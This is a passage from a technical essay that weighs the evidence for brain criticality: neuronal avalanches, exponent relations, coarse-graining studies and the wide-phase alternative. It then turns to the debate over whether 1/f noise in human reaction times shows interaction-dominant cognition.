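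Beggs and Plenz found that the probability of an avalanche fell with its size as a power law with an exponent near 3/2. Activity at one electrode led on average to activity at about one other, so σ was close to 1. When they used only 15 or 30 of the electrodes, the power law ended at a smaller size, which suggests that the array, not the tissue, set the upper limit. In *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011) later found that a power law fitted avalanche sizes significantly better than an exponential, lognormal or gamma distribution.

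The value 3/2 depends partly on the width of the time bins. Wider bins join separate avalanches, which makes large ones more common and lowers the exponent. Beggs and Plenz matched the bin width to the average delay between signals at different electrodes, and other widths gave other exponents. In recordings from electrodes deep in human brains, *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep* found that the exponent fell from about 3.1 to 1.3 as the bins became over 100 times wider. The distribution remained a power law throughout, which supports scale-free activity, but any particular exponent is hard to interpret because it changes with the bin width.

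### Sandpiles and thermostats

A branching process is critical only if someone sets σ to 1. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld showed in 1987 how a system could reach a critical state by itself. In their model, grains of sand land one at a time on a square grid. A site with four grains topples and gives one to each neighbour, which may then topple too, and grains that cross the edge are lost. The next grain lands only when the toppling has stopped. The pile eventually produces avalanches of all sizes.

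To see why, imagine a closed pile that neither gains nor loses grains. If it has few grains, any toppling soon stops, but if it has many, toppling continues indefinitely. The number of grains is therefore a control parameter with a critical value. If the edges are opened and grains are added, the number adjusts itself towards the critical value, because a quiet pile gains grains and an active one loses them over the edge. This is self-organised criticality, in which a system's own activity brings it to a critical point. It requires slow driving and fast relaxation, so that one avalanche ends before the next begins.

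Nothing in the sandpile measures how close it is to the critical point or corrects the difference. Tuning by feedback works more like a thermostat. Neurons that fire too little can strengthen their incoming connections, and neurons that fire too much can weaken them. Suppose that outside input activates h units per step in a branching process. The average activity is then

A = h/(1 − σ)

If feedback holds A at a fixed level, σ settles at 1 − h/A. This makes σ 0.99 when outside input accounts for 1% of the activity, but only 0.8 when it accounts for 20%. Feedback that regulates only firing rates can therefore bring an isolated culture close to criticality, but it would leave a brain area with strong outside input well below criticality.

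Some models combine features of self-organised and tuned criticality. In *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality*, Simões, Andrade and colleagues (2025) simulate neurons that are driven slowly, as a sandpile is, but for each network size they have to tune the rate at which synapses recover. The model's critical state is therefore not self-organised in Bak's sense, even though its avalanches have the expected exponents of about 3/2 and 2.

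### Exponents and shapes

A power law by itself is weak evidence of criticality. In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, Touboul and Destexhe (2015) note that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random would produce words whose frequencies follow a power law. They also point out that positive peaks in the local field potential, which are unrelated to neuronal firing, give the same power laws as the negative peaks that researchers use to find avalanches. When Nima Dehghani and colleagues analysed the firing of single neurons in cats, monkeys and humans, a combination of two exponentials fitted the data better than a power law.

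A stronger test compares the three exponents. Call them τ for size, α for duration and γ for the growth of average size with duration. If size grows as T^γ, avalanches that last longer than T are roughly those larger than T^γ. The share of avalanches longer than T falls as T^−(α−1), and the share larger than T^γ falls as T^−γ(τ−1). These shares must be equal, so

(α − 1)/(τ − 1) = γ

For the critical branching process this gives 1/0.5 = 2, as it should. Other critical systems can have different exponents that also satisfy the relation.

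Friedman, Ito and colleagues (2012), in *Universal Critical Dynamics in High Resolution Neuronal Avalanche Data*, tested it on slices of rat cortex kept in culture for about a month. Their 512 electrodes, spaced 0.06 mm apart, let them distinguish the spikes of 100 to 340 individual neurons. In the two cultures they classed as critical, they found τ = 1.6 ± 0.2, α = 1.7 ± 0.2 and γ = 1.3 ± 0.05. The first two values predict a γ of 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2, which agrees with the measured value. But the errors are large enough that anything from 0.6 to 2.3 would also have agreed.

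The relation between exponents also leaves out how an avalanche develops. At a critical point, long avalanches should look like magnified short ones. If s(t, T) is the average number of neurons firing at time t in an avalanche of duration T, then

s(t, T) = T^(γ−1) · F(t/T)

with the same curve F for every duration. For γ = 1.3, an avalanche that lasts twice as long should be about 1.23 times as high at its peak. Researchers test this by rescaling the average profiles and checking whether they fall on a single curve, which they call shape collapse. A whole curve can fail to match in many more ways than a single number.

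The avalanche profiles of Friedman and colleagues' two critical cultures collapsed onto a curve close to an upside-down parabola. When the researchers shuffled the data, the collapse disappeared. They classed the other eight cultures as subcritical or supercritical. This variety is evidence that cortical tissue has distinct phases on either side of a transition, and it suggests that cultures do not reliably tune themselves to that transition.

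Drugs can push a culture below or above criticality. In *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality*, Simões, Lombardi and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings from untreated cultures, cultures with weakened excitation and cultures with blocked inhibition. Weakened excitation gave small avalanches with exponential distributions, and blocked inhibition gave a surplus of avalanches that spread across the whole array. The researchers also used a test from thermodynamics that looks for a peak in a quantity like specific heat. The peak was just as strong in the supercritical cultures as in the critical ones, so the test can rule out a subcritical network but cannot distinguish a critical network from a supercritical one.

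### Power laws from neurons that ignore each other

Touboul and Destexhe tested whether critical-looking avalanches require a critical point. They simulated a network in which inhibition is stronger than excitation. Spreading activity triggers enough inhibition to silence the network, so it fires in irregular bursts. The network is well away from any transition and recovers from disturbances within milliseconds, so it shows no critical slowing down. Its avalanches still follow power laws, and their shapes collapse onto a single curve when rescaled.

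They then removed the connections between units. In this second model, 2,000 units fire at random but share a firing rate that drifts up and down. This model also produces power laws and shape collapse.

Part of the reason takes only a few lines of mathematics. Suppose that the shared rate changes slowly, and let x be the chance that no unit fires in a given bin. An avalanche of T bins needs a silent bin, T active ones and another silent bin, so its probability is x²(1 − x)^T. With very many units, small differences in their firing rate change x enormously, and the possible values of x get weights proportional to 1/x. Averaging over them gives

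∫ x(1 − x)^T dx = 1/((T + 1)(T + 2))

with x running from 0 to 1. For long avalanches this is close to 1/T², the duration exponent of a critical branching process, although nothing in this model spreads from one unit to another.

| System | τ | α | Measured γ | γ predicted by the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching process | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Friedman and colleagues' clearest critical culture | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
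| Touboul and Destexhe's network | 1.42 | 2.11 | 1.5 | 2.64 |
| Touboul and Destexhe's unconnected units | 1.47 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Both of Touboul and Destexhe's models violate the relation between exponents, which the culture satisfies. Touboul and Destexhe describe their values of γ, 1.4 and 1.5, as consistent with those from cultures, but both are outside the range of 1.3 ± 0.05. Their models are therefore a strong objection to relying on power laws or shape collapse, but a weaker one to Friedman and colleagues, who checked all three exponents. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, says in the university's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019) that simple power laws can arise from random noise, and he calls the exponent relation the only true signature of criticality so far.

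But the derivation of the relation above doesn't assume a critical point, only that size and duration follow power laws and grow together. *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026) makes this point and cites three papers as showing that non-critical systems can satisfy the relation, but one of them, Touboul and Destexhe's, reports that the relation fails. The argument holds without that paper, because the relation can be used to test whether activity is scale-free but not to identify the cause.

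Recording too few neurons can make a critical network appear subcritical. Suppose an avalanche has one active neuron in each of ten successive bins, and the electrodes can detect half of the neurons. The chance of seeing the whole avalanche is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. It will usually look like several short avalanches or none. In a living brain, many avalanches may also happen at once, and then the gaps between them disappear and several look like one.

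### Grouping thousands of neurons

Recordings from hundreds or thousands of neurons allow a test closer to Wilson's treatment of magnets. Leenoy Meshulam, William Bialek and colleagues developed a version whose blocks are made of neurons with similar activity instead of neighbouring atoms. They add together the activity of the two most correlated neurons, then of the next most correlated pair, and so on until every neuron has a partner. Repeating this with the pairs gives groups of 4, 8, 16 and more. Each time the groups double in size, the variance of a group's activity doubles if the neurons are independent and quadruples if they all do the same thing. As the groups grow, the distribution of their activity approaches a bell curve if the neurons are independent, but keeps a different shape at a critical point.

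In *Quasiuniversal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics*, Morales, di Santo and Muñoz applied this method to 16 areas of the mouse brain. In every area, the variance of a group's activity grew as a power of group size, with an average exponent of 1.38 ± 0.08, so doubling the group's size multiplied the variance by about 2.6. The time over which a group's activity stayed correlated also grew as a power of group size, with an exponent of 0.22 ± 0.05. The distributions of activity did not approach a bell curve, and all these features vanished when the researchers shuffled the spikes. Unlike avalanche studies, this method does not need silent gaps, which are rare in an awake brain.

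Shared input could also produce this scaling. Other researchers had found similar scaling in a model of unconnected neurons that respond to the same hidden signals, though the model needed some tuning. Morales and colleagues therefore separately estimated how close each area was to instability. They assumed a network in which each neuron's activity fades on its own, and each neuron receives random noise and responds to the others in proportion to their activity. If λ is the strength of the network's most persistent pattern of feedback, a disturbance with this pattern dies away at the rate 1 − λ, so the network becomes unstable at λ = 1.

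They estimated λ from how widely the covariances between pairs of neurons vary. With Δ as the relative spread of the covariances and N as the number of neurons in the network, the formula is

λ = √(1 − 1/√(1 + NΔ²))

The average over all areas was 0.978 ± 0.009. At that value, the most persistent disturbance lasts about 45 times as long as it would in an isolated neuron. This estimate assumes a network of 10,000 neurons. The same spread would give only 0.84 for 200 neurons and 0.993 for 100,000, so the estimate depends on how many neurons one counts as part of the network. A second method, which compares the whole pattern of covariances with the model and is less sensitive to missing neurons, gave 0.95 for the motor cortex. Both methods assume that the noise in each neuron is independent. A signal shared by many neurons would also change the covariances, so the estimates weaken the objection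 about hidden inputs but do not remove it.

Different measures can also disagree about which brain area is closest to criticality. *Hierarchical organization of critical brain dynamics* (Cambrainha, Castro and colleagues, 2026) compared areas of the mouse's visual system and hippocampus. The primary visual cortex was furthest from trivial behaviour when judged by the variance of grouped neurons, and the signs of criticality weakened in later stages of visual processing. The order was reversed when the areas were judged by how correlation times grow with group size. If closeness to criticality were a single quantity that controlled everything else, the two measures should have ranked the areas in the same order.

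The exponents in that study obeyed a predicted relation, β = (3 − α)/2, where α describes how variance grows and β describes how often a group is silent. (This α is unrelated to avalanche durations.) The values from Morales and colleagues also fit, since their α of 1.38 predicts a β of 0.81 and they measured 0.79. But independent neurons, with α = 1 and β = 1, satisfy the relation too, so satisfying it doesn't show that a network is critical.

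### One universality class or several?

If brains and cultures belonged to the universality class of the simplest branching process, their exponents would be 3/2, 2 and 2, the last of which is γ. Friedman and colleagues found a γ of 1.3 in their cultures, which differs from 2 by many times the error. In their simulations, γ was 2 when every neuron was equally likely to trigger every other. It fell to 1.3 only when they used the connection strengths they had inferred from the cultures. Adding other realistic features, such as a rest period after each spike, did not bring γ to 1.3.

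The wiring of the culture therefore affects the exponent. This is compatible with universality if networks fall into a few classes based on some general feature of their wiring, as magnets do based on the number of directions in which their atoms can point. But someone would have to identify that feature. If γ varied continuously with the details of the connections, the branching process would not be a minimal model of these cultures, because it would leave out details that affect γ.

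Different preparations also give different results. Friedman and colleagues examined ten cultures grown from separated neurons, whose connections differ from those in slices. Seven showed an approximate shape collapse, but with other exponents. *Neuronal avalanche dynamics indicates different universality classes in neuronal cultures* likewise argues for more than one class. It also explains that finding the exponents 3/2 and 2 would reveal little about the mechanism, because almost all known models of self-organised criticality reduce to a critical branching process if activity never returns to the same place.

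Avalanches also differ in shape. *Symmetry breaking and avalanche shapes in modular neural networks* (de Candia, Conte and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that found nearly symmetrical avalanches in awake mice and in human depth recordings. In zebrafish larvae and premature infants, avalanches tended to rise quickly and fade slowly. The paper reproduces both shapes with a network divided into modules. If the modules do not suppress one another, activity at the critical point rises in all of them together, and the avalanches are symmetrical or rise slowly. If they do, one module can dominate, which breaks the symmetry between them, and avalanches of intermediate duration rise quickly and fade slowly. The transitions in these two cases have the same exponents for the growth of activity and its fluctuations, so avalanches can differ in shape even when these exponents are the same.

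Bin width and missing neurons affect the measured exponents, so it is too early to say how many universality classes there are. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by recording from several preparations with the same array, applying the same thresholds, and removing neurons from the larger recordings until all have the same number. If the exponents still differed, the differences would come from the tissue.

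### A wide phase instead of a critical point

Sipling and colleagues accept that power laws are everywhere in cortical activity, but offer a different explanation. Neurons need resources to fire, such as chemical energy and vesicles, the small packets that hold neurotransmitter. Firing uses these up within milliseconds, but they recover much more slowly, so the supply at each place reflects how active that place has recently been. Later activity spreads more easily where neurons have rested, so past avalanches influence later ones. Distant neurons can therefore become correlated without being directly connected.

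Sun and colleagues simulated a sheet of excitatory and inhibitory neurons and varied τ_D, which measures how slowly the resources change compared with the activity. When τ_D was below about 25, there was little activity, and when it was above about 82, activity never stopped. Between these values, avalanche sizes followed power laws and correlations extended across almost the whole sheet. On this account, scale-free activity occurs throughout a phase, so brains don't need to be tuned to the boundary between two phases.

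The account has a clear advantage over self-organised criticality, which assumes that there is a critical point to be attracted to. Sipling and colleagues note that nobody has derived such a point from a realistic model of the cortex with Wilson's method. But a range from 25 to 82 is only about a factor of three, and a critical point looks blurred in any small system because the correlations reach the edges before they stop growing. Repeating the simulation on larger sheets would help show whether the range is a phase, in which case it would stay the same, or a blurred critical point, in which case it would keep shrinking towards a single value.

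Woodrow Shew, a physicist at the University of Arkansas who works with Hengen, denies that criticality requires such fine tuning. In an interview, *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition* (Middlebrooks, 2025), he argues that a real brain has thousands of control parameters, so the critical settings fill a large volume rather than a single point. This is not quite right, because one condition on a thousand parameters leaves a surface with 999 dimensions. That surface contains many critical settings but has no volume, so a random change will nearly always move the brain off it. Shew also argues, more convincingly, that the benefits of criticality fade gradually with distance from it, so a brain could have most of them by staying close.

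### Recovery, sleep and overlapping networks

Hengen and Shew argue for criticality in a 2025 review, *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, which includes a meta-analysis of 143 datasets published between 2003 and 2024. They conclude that the long dispute over whether brains show criticality results from a single methodological choice unrelated to the brain's dynamics. If so, much of the negative evidence no longer counts against criticality. But the meta-analysis cannot settle the dispute with Sipling and colleagues, who expect the same scale-free activity. More datasets showing it would not distinguish a critical point from a wide phase.

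Evidence that a brain returns to a particular state after a disturbance is more relevant. Zhengyu Ma, Hengen and colleagues reported in 2019 that blocking vision in one eye disrupted the power laws in the visual cortex, and that the power laws returned over about a day. Supporters take this as a sign that the brain regulates its distance from criticality much as the body regulates its temperature. Sipling and colleagues reply that a strong disturbance would also disrupt the slow resources, and that scale-free activity would return once these had built up again.

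The time recovery takes limits this reply. Sipling and colleagues say that vesicles recover within seconds and the supply of chemical energy within minutes. The only process they list that takes hours to days is synaptic scaling, in which neurons adjust the strength of their connections to regulate their own activity. Synaptic scaling is also an obvious candidate for the regulating mechanism that supporters of criticality need, so the recovery is hard to count as evidence for either side.

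The evidence on sleep is also mixed. In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen says that being awake moves the brain away from criticality and that sleep resets it. But Sooter, Fontenele and colleagues, including Hengen and Shew, found in *Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series* (2026) that the cortex of mice and rats is closest to criticality when the animals are awake, and moves away during sleep. Both could be true if the brain drifts slowly away from criticality during the day, jumps further away on falling asleep and resets by morning. If so, an animal should be closest to criticality just after waking.

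Sooter and colleagues measure distance from criticality by coarse-graining in time. They fit a model that predicts the activity in each time step from a weighted sum of earlier steps plus noise, and then discard the faster fluctuations. The model is critical if the weights add up to exactly 1, because fluctuations then remain on every time scale. Otherwise, what remains eventually looks like pure noise. The distance is the rate, in bits per unit of time, at which an observer could learn that the data come from the fitted model and not from the nearest critical one. This measure avoids an arbitrary choice of parameters and can track changes in a brain from moment to moment. But it does not show whether the fluctuations in a single series come from interactions between neurons or from a slow input.

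Signs of criticality also vary with behaviour. Hengen told Middlebrooks that the brain of a rat pressing a lever for the 25,000th time does not look critical, but that it returns to criticality as soon as the rat walks away. He explains that a well-practised action needs a simple, repetitive pattern. Yet Cambrainha and colleagues found stronger signs of criticality when trained mice were performing a visual task than when they passively saw the same images. The hypothesis can accommodate either result unless it predicts which tasks will move a brain away from criticality.

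*Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality* (Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues, October 2026) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. The researchers analysed recordings of thousands of neurons across the visual cortex of awake mice, separating the activity into overlapping patterns, each with its own avalanches. They found several subnetworks at different distances from the critical point. The subnetworks linked to the animal's arousal spread most widely and were closest to criticality. Researchers who record from a narrow field of view would miss these overlapping avalanches and judge the cortex to be subcritical.

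If they are right, asking whether a whole brain area is critical may be the wrong question. But the most critical avalanches are linked to arousal, which affects many neurons at once, and in Touboul and Destexhe's second model a shared signal produces avalanches among unconnected neurons. It would help to check whether the activity in these avalanches travels along known connections, with matching delays, or rises everywhere at once.

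### Would criticality explain what brains can do?

Even if brains are near a critical point, that may not be why they work well. In simulations, simple networks transmit the most information when their branching parameter is near 1, because signals neither die out nor grow until they overwhelm the network. Hengen goes much further and says in *A unified theory of the mind* that brains need criticality to think, remember and learn.

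Responses in the branching process also become less reliable as σ approaches 1. Suppose that a stimulus activates 100 units. At σ = 0.9, the total response averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 300. At σ = 0.99, it averages 10,000, but the standard deviation is almost as large as the average, so the size of the response is a less reliable guide to the strength of the stimulus. Real networks cannot keep increasing their response in this way because they run out of neurons, but an animal that needs reliable responses may still do better some distance below the critical point.

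Other work also weakens the link between criticality and function. Touboul and Destexhe found that the variety of firing patterns in their network, a common indicator of how much information it could carry, was as high in a state with no avalanches as in the state with power laws. Sipling and colleagues add that scale-free activity could bring the same advantages throughout a phase, not only at a critical point, and that a brain may need only to perform adequately while using little energy.

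Simões, Andrade and colleagues use criticality to explain why neurons fire less often in larger brains. In their critical networks, total firing grows as N^0.46 without inhibition and N^0.37 with it, where N is the number of neurons. Estimates for real brains are about N^0.76 across rodents and N^0.86 across primates. With ten times as many neurons, each neuron should therefore fire at 23 to 29% of its former rate according to the model, but at 58 to 72% according to the estimates. The model correctly predicts that the rate falls but overestimates by how much. Simões, Lombardi and colleagues also report that neurons fire less often in larger versions of their model when it is not critical, so the fall in rate is not evidence for criticality.

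Hengen also cites evidence from Alzheimer's disease. According to *A unified theory of the mind*, the build-up of tau protein disrupts criticality, and mice with Alzheimer's-like symptoms learned faster after a sleep treatment that strengthened criticality. But tau damages neurons in many ways, and sleep affects more than how close the brain is to a critical point. A convincing experiment would move the brain towards or away from criticality with several unrelated treatments, and test whether learning varies with its distance from criticality whichever treatment the animals receive.

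### Slowing the resources

Sipling and colleagues propose an experiment that could decide between their account and the critical brain hypothesis. Experimenters would place a culture on an electrode array to measure its avalanches, and use a microscope to track how fast its neurons recycle vesicles. They would then add increasing doses of 2-deoxyglucose, which blocks the breakdown of sugar. With less energy, vesicles should recover more slowly, which raises τ_D. The culture's power-law distributions should soon become exponential if it was near a critical point, but should persist until τ_D had changed a great deal if it was in a wide phase.

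An energy shortage may also make neurons less excitable, which would move a critical culture away from its critical point whatever happened to the vesicles. The experimenters could control for this by giving a second group of cultures a drug that reduces firing by the same amount without slowing vesicle recovery. Feedback could also return a critical culture to its critical point during the experiment, which would make its power laws look more robust than they are.

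Recording continuously for several days after each change would deal with the second problem. A critical culture that regulates itself should lose its power laws within minutes and regain them over hours or days, while τ_D is still high, whereas a culture in the middle of a wide phase should never lose them. If a drug that blocks synaptic scaling also prevented the recovery, that would be good evidence that feedback had been holding the culture near its critical point.

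## Slow fluctuations in reaction times

Some psychologists have looked for signs of criticality in behaviour instead of in recordings from neurons. Their evidence is the variation in a person's reaction times over hundreds of repetitions of the same simple task. Runs of slow responses alternate with runs of fast ones, and some runs last for hundreds of trials. The trials are therefore not independent, although experimenters usually assume they are and average the variation away.

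David Gilden, Thomas Thornton and Mark Mallon reported such drift in 1995. In their timing task, which Holden describes in *Gauging the Fractal Dimension of Response Times from Cognitive Tasks*, people pressed a button each time they thought a set interval had passed, 1,000 times in a session. The intervals ranged from a third of a second to ten seconds.

One can break such a series into regular waves, some lasting a few trials and others hundreds. The power of a wave is its squared height, and f is its frequency. Gilden and his colleagues found that power fell roughly as 1/f, so the slowest waves were the largest. More generally,

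power ∝ 1/f^α

If trials are independent, waves of every length have the same power and α is 0. In a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random step, α is 2. Researchers call a series with an α of 1 "1/f noise" or "pink noise". In such a series, a wave that lasts 500 trials has 100 times the power of one that lasts 5, and is ten times as high. In practice, researchers also use these names when α is well away from 1. Holden's own example, one person's attempts to mark out 690 milliseconds, has an α of 0.59.

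The time people take to make decisions also drifts slowly. *Fluctuations in the Time Required for Elementary Decisions* reports 1/f noise in four experiments with common tasks. In one of them, six people each judged 1,056 times whether a letter shown at various angles was mirror-reversed. According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, the drift can account for more of the variation in people's responses than the experimenter's manipulations do.

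*Self-Organization of Cognitive Performance* (Van Orden, Holden and Turvey, 2003) added two tasks that involve hardly any deliberate judgement. In one, students said "ta" into a microphone as soon as a row of symbols appeared. In the other, they read single words aloud.

| | Simple reactions | Word naming |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 20 |
| Trials per person | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Range of α | 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.14 to 0.49 |
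| Mean α | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Mean α after shuffling the trials | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Drift of this kind makes averages less reliable than they would be if trials were independent. The standard deviation of an average of N independent trials is proportional to N^−0.5, but for one person in the first experiment the exponent was −0.29. Averages of 16 of this person's trials would therefore have a standard deviation 45% as large as that of single trials, compared with 25% if the trials were independent.

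### From drift to interacting processes

Psychologists have long treated a reaction time as the sum of the times taken by separate mental components. In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders subtracted the time people need for a simple reaction from the time they need for a choice, and took the difference as the duration of the decision. The subtraction works only if no component changes how the others work. Van Orden and colleagues call a system that meets this condition component-dominant. In an interaction-dominant system, the processes continually alter one another, so their effects multiply instead of adding, and nobody can recover each part's contribution from the behaviour of the whole.

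They argue that pink noise shows that people are systems of the second kind. Drift over hundreds of trials cannot come from processes that start with a stimulus and end with the response. The drift has no typical duration, so a single slow process such as fatigue would not explain it. It also occurs in tasks that have little in common, so it is hard to assign to one specialised part of the mind. But systems near a critical point coordinate their activity over many time scales and can produce 1/f noise. Van Orden and colleagues conclude that mind and body organise themselves to stay near such points. They adopt a proposal by the philosopher Alicia Juarrero that a person's intentions maintain this state, in which a small change of circumstances can determine which of many actions the person takes.

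The argument that the drift outlasts a trial is sound, and it is a reason not to treat trials as independent. The argument from different tasks is weaker. Gilden and his colleagues had found little or no pink noise in simple reactions, so Gilden attributed it to the processes behind discrimination and choice. Van Orden and colleagues reply that the random waits before each signal in the earlier experiment added noise and hid the drift, so they used fixed waits instead. But as Wagenmakers, Farrell and Ratcliff point out in *Human Cognition and a Pile of Sand*, people can anticipate a signal that always comes after the same wait. The participants may have been timing the signal as well as reacting to it, and timing tasks were already known to produce strong drift.

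The step from pink noise to self-organised criticality is the most doubtful. Van Orden and colleagues themselves say that pink noise is "a necessary consequence" of self-organised criticality but not sufficient evidence for it. Even the claim of necessity is too strong, because Wagenmakers and colleagues describe a model sandpile whose total mass fluctuates as 1/f when new grains land along its walls, but not when they land in the interior.

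### Imitating 1/f noise with independent processes

Wagenmakers and colleagues also object that 1/f noise can arise without any interaction between components. They borrow an explanation from the economist Clive Granger, who showed in 1980 that a sum of many independent processes can produce such noise if the effect of past values fades at different rates in different processes. The components could be separate groups of neurons.

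A few processes are enough to imitate 1/f noise over the range of a typical experiment. Suppose that each process carries over a share φ of its last value to the next trial and adds fresh noise:

x(t) = φ·x(t − 1) + noise

Suppose there are three such processes, with φ = 0.4, 0.9 and 0.99, and the noise is scaled so that all three have the same variance. A disturbance to the first fades within a few trials, while a disturbance to the third takes hundreds of trials to fade. The processes don't affect each other, and the reaction time depends on their sum. The table gives the power of waves of different lengths relative to that of a wave 10 trials long. The last column adds a fourth process with φ = 0.999.

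| Length of wave, in trials | Exact 1/f noise | Sum of three processes | Sum of four processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| 300 | 30 | 26 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 74 | 96 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 95 | 261 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 99 | 740 |

From 10 to 1,000 trials, the power of the three-process sum grows with an average exponent of 0.93. In a noisy series of about 1,000 trials, the sum would be very hard to distinguish from 1/f noise. Yet the effects of its components add, and someone who knew the three values of φ could study each process separately.

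Fewer processes may be enough to produce a rougher approximation of 1/f noise. *Origins of 1/f noise in human music performance from short-range autocorrelations* describes simulations in which each value depended directly on only the previous two, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4. The exponents of these simulations also suggested 1/f noise.

Van Orden and colleagues had compared their data only with shuffled trials, a test that can show there is drift but not what kind. Wagenmakers and colleagues fitted 18 models to each person's series. In nine of them, the influence of a trial on later ones fades quickly. The other nine add a constant for long-range influence, which fades slowly, as a power law. Since extra constants always improve the fit, they compared the models on two standard scores that penalise extra constants, AIC mildly and BIC more heavily. The next table shows for how many people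 a long-range model scored best.

| | Mild penalty (AIC) | Heavy penalty (BIC) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reactions | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Word naming | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The support for long-range influence is therefore modest. Oddly, it is more consistent for word naming, where the drift was weaker.

Even if long-range models had clearly fitted the data best, this would not have shown that the components interact. Granger's infinite sum also has long-range influence, and its components are independent. A long-range model might even have fitted the three-process sum above better than any of the nine short-range models. That sum is equivalent to a short-range model in which each value depends on three earlier ones, but the nine models allow at most two.

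### Longer series

If the drift comes from a few processes, it should level off, as the three-process sum does beyond about 1,000 trials. Van Orden, Holden and Turvey (2005), in *Human Cognition and 1/f Scaling*, looked for this in longer series and found no sign of it. One of their earlier participants completed 4,096 reactions in one session and 8,192 in another, which took about three hours. In the slowest quarter of the frequencies, α was 0.75 for the shorter series and 0.94 for the longer one, compared with 0.95 in this person's original series.

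They also blame the modest result of the model comparison on data preparation. Before the analysis, both teams had removed any gradual trend from each series. This lowers the power of the slowest waves, which flattens the spectrum at the same end where short-range models predict flattening. But leaving trends in has the opposite effect. Somebody who reacts to 8,192 signals in a row gets tired, and a steady slowing adds power to the slowest waves whether or not the rest of the series is pink. Van Orden and colleagues concede that such trends favour their own account.

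The long series does count against the three processes in the table, but not against four processes, which come close to 1/f noise up to several thousand trials. The evidence about the slowest fluctuations is thin, since only eight of the waves in a series of 8,192 trials last longer than 1,000 trials. Doubling the series would take about six hours and add only one wave slower than the slowest of these.

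Van Orden and colleagues reject such models partly because they need another process whenever the series gets longer. They cite a study in which people rated their self-esteem twice a day for 512 days, and the ratings also showed pink noise. They think it would take an implausible coincidence for so many separate processes to combine to produce pink noise. However, the sums in the table used round numbers and equal variances, with no further tuning, and each new process extended the range about tenfold. Human exponents are not very consistent either, ranging from 0.14 to 1.00 in the two experiments of 2003.

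Supporters of pink noise attribute the low exponents to independent noise added to the drift, for example because some words take longer to say than others. The power at frequency f is then c/f + w, where c and w are constants. This noise would flatten the spectrum at high frequencies, whereas a short-range process flattens it at low frequencies, so the two explanations can be tested against each other. But the formula adds two independent sources, so anyone who uses it accepts that at least some effects in a reaction time add.

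Statisticians have not settled whether reaction times are truly fractal. In 2014, Wijnants disputed a finding, reached with the same set of 18 models, that one series of simple reaction times was not (*A comment on “Measuring fractality” by Stadnitski (2012)*). *Temporal Structure in Sensorimotor Variability* warns that the most popular methods have difficulty telling long-range from short-range influence.

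### Bursts and broken tools

A power spectrum cannot show whether processes add or multiply, so some researchers look at how the fluctuations are distributed in time. In a series with bursts, large and small fluctuations can grow at different rates as the length of observation increases. No single exponent then describes them all, and the series is called multifractal. A sum of independent processes like those in the table, driven by normally distributed noise, needs only one exponent. Researchers can therefore compare a person's series with artificial ones that have the same spectrum and distribution of values but are otherwise random. If the real series has a wider range of exponents, it is not such a sum.

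In *Self-Organized Criticality, Plasticity and Sensorimotor Coupling*, Aguilera, Barandiaran and colleagues (2015) describe this test as a way to make sure that the interactions are nonlinear. It is a better test of interaction than the exponent α, but it does not show what interacts with what. Suppose that a person's attention rises and falls, and that reaction times vary more when it is low. The level of attention then scales the noise, and the series has bursts. The mind could still consist of an attention process and a response process that experimenters can study separately.

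Changing the connection between a person and a tool comes closer to testing an interaction directly. In 2010, Dobromir Dotov, Lin Nie and Anthony Chemero had people steer an object on a screen with a computer mouse, and briefly disturbed the mouse's control of the object. While the mouse worked normally, people's hand movements showed 1/f-like fluctuations, which became weaker during the disturbance. Michael Silberstein and Chemero took such measurements as a sign that a person and a smoothly working tool can form a single cognitive system.

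The experiment has an advantage over long series of reaction times, because the researchers disrupted the mouse and the exponent α changed with it. But people also make sudden corrections when a mouse malfunctions, and these add fast fluctuations that lower α even if hand, eye and mouse are separate components whose effects add. A brief disturbance also contains few slow fluctuations, so α describes a narrow range of time scales. One could control for the corrections by having people use a working mouse to copy the hand movements that others made during the disturbance. If α fell just as much, the movements would explain the change, not the broken connection.

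### Asking for concrete models

In 2005, Wagenmakers and colleagues complained that analogies with sandpiles and heated oil were not a model of cognition. Nobody had said what in the mind corresponded to a grain of sand or to adding one, or how an avalanche became a reaction time. By contrast, the standard model of simple choices, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, predicts how often people err and how their reaction times are distributed. It did not account for slow fluctuations, but they suggested adding slow changes to its parameters. They also proposed a model in which people occasionally switch strategy, which abruptly changes their speed. Van Orden and colleagues objected that this would produce visible terraces in the data. Wagenmakers and colleagues answered that a little ordinary noise makes the terraces hard to see.

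Van Orden and colleagues replied that an emergent pattern does not need a model of its parts and, appealing to universality, argued for modelling the large-scale behaviour. But the exponents vary between people and between tasks. Wilson derived the exponents for magnets from their general features, and nobody has done the same for minds. The details matter even in piles of grains, since some kinds of pile produce 1/f noise with rice but not with sand.

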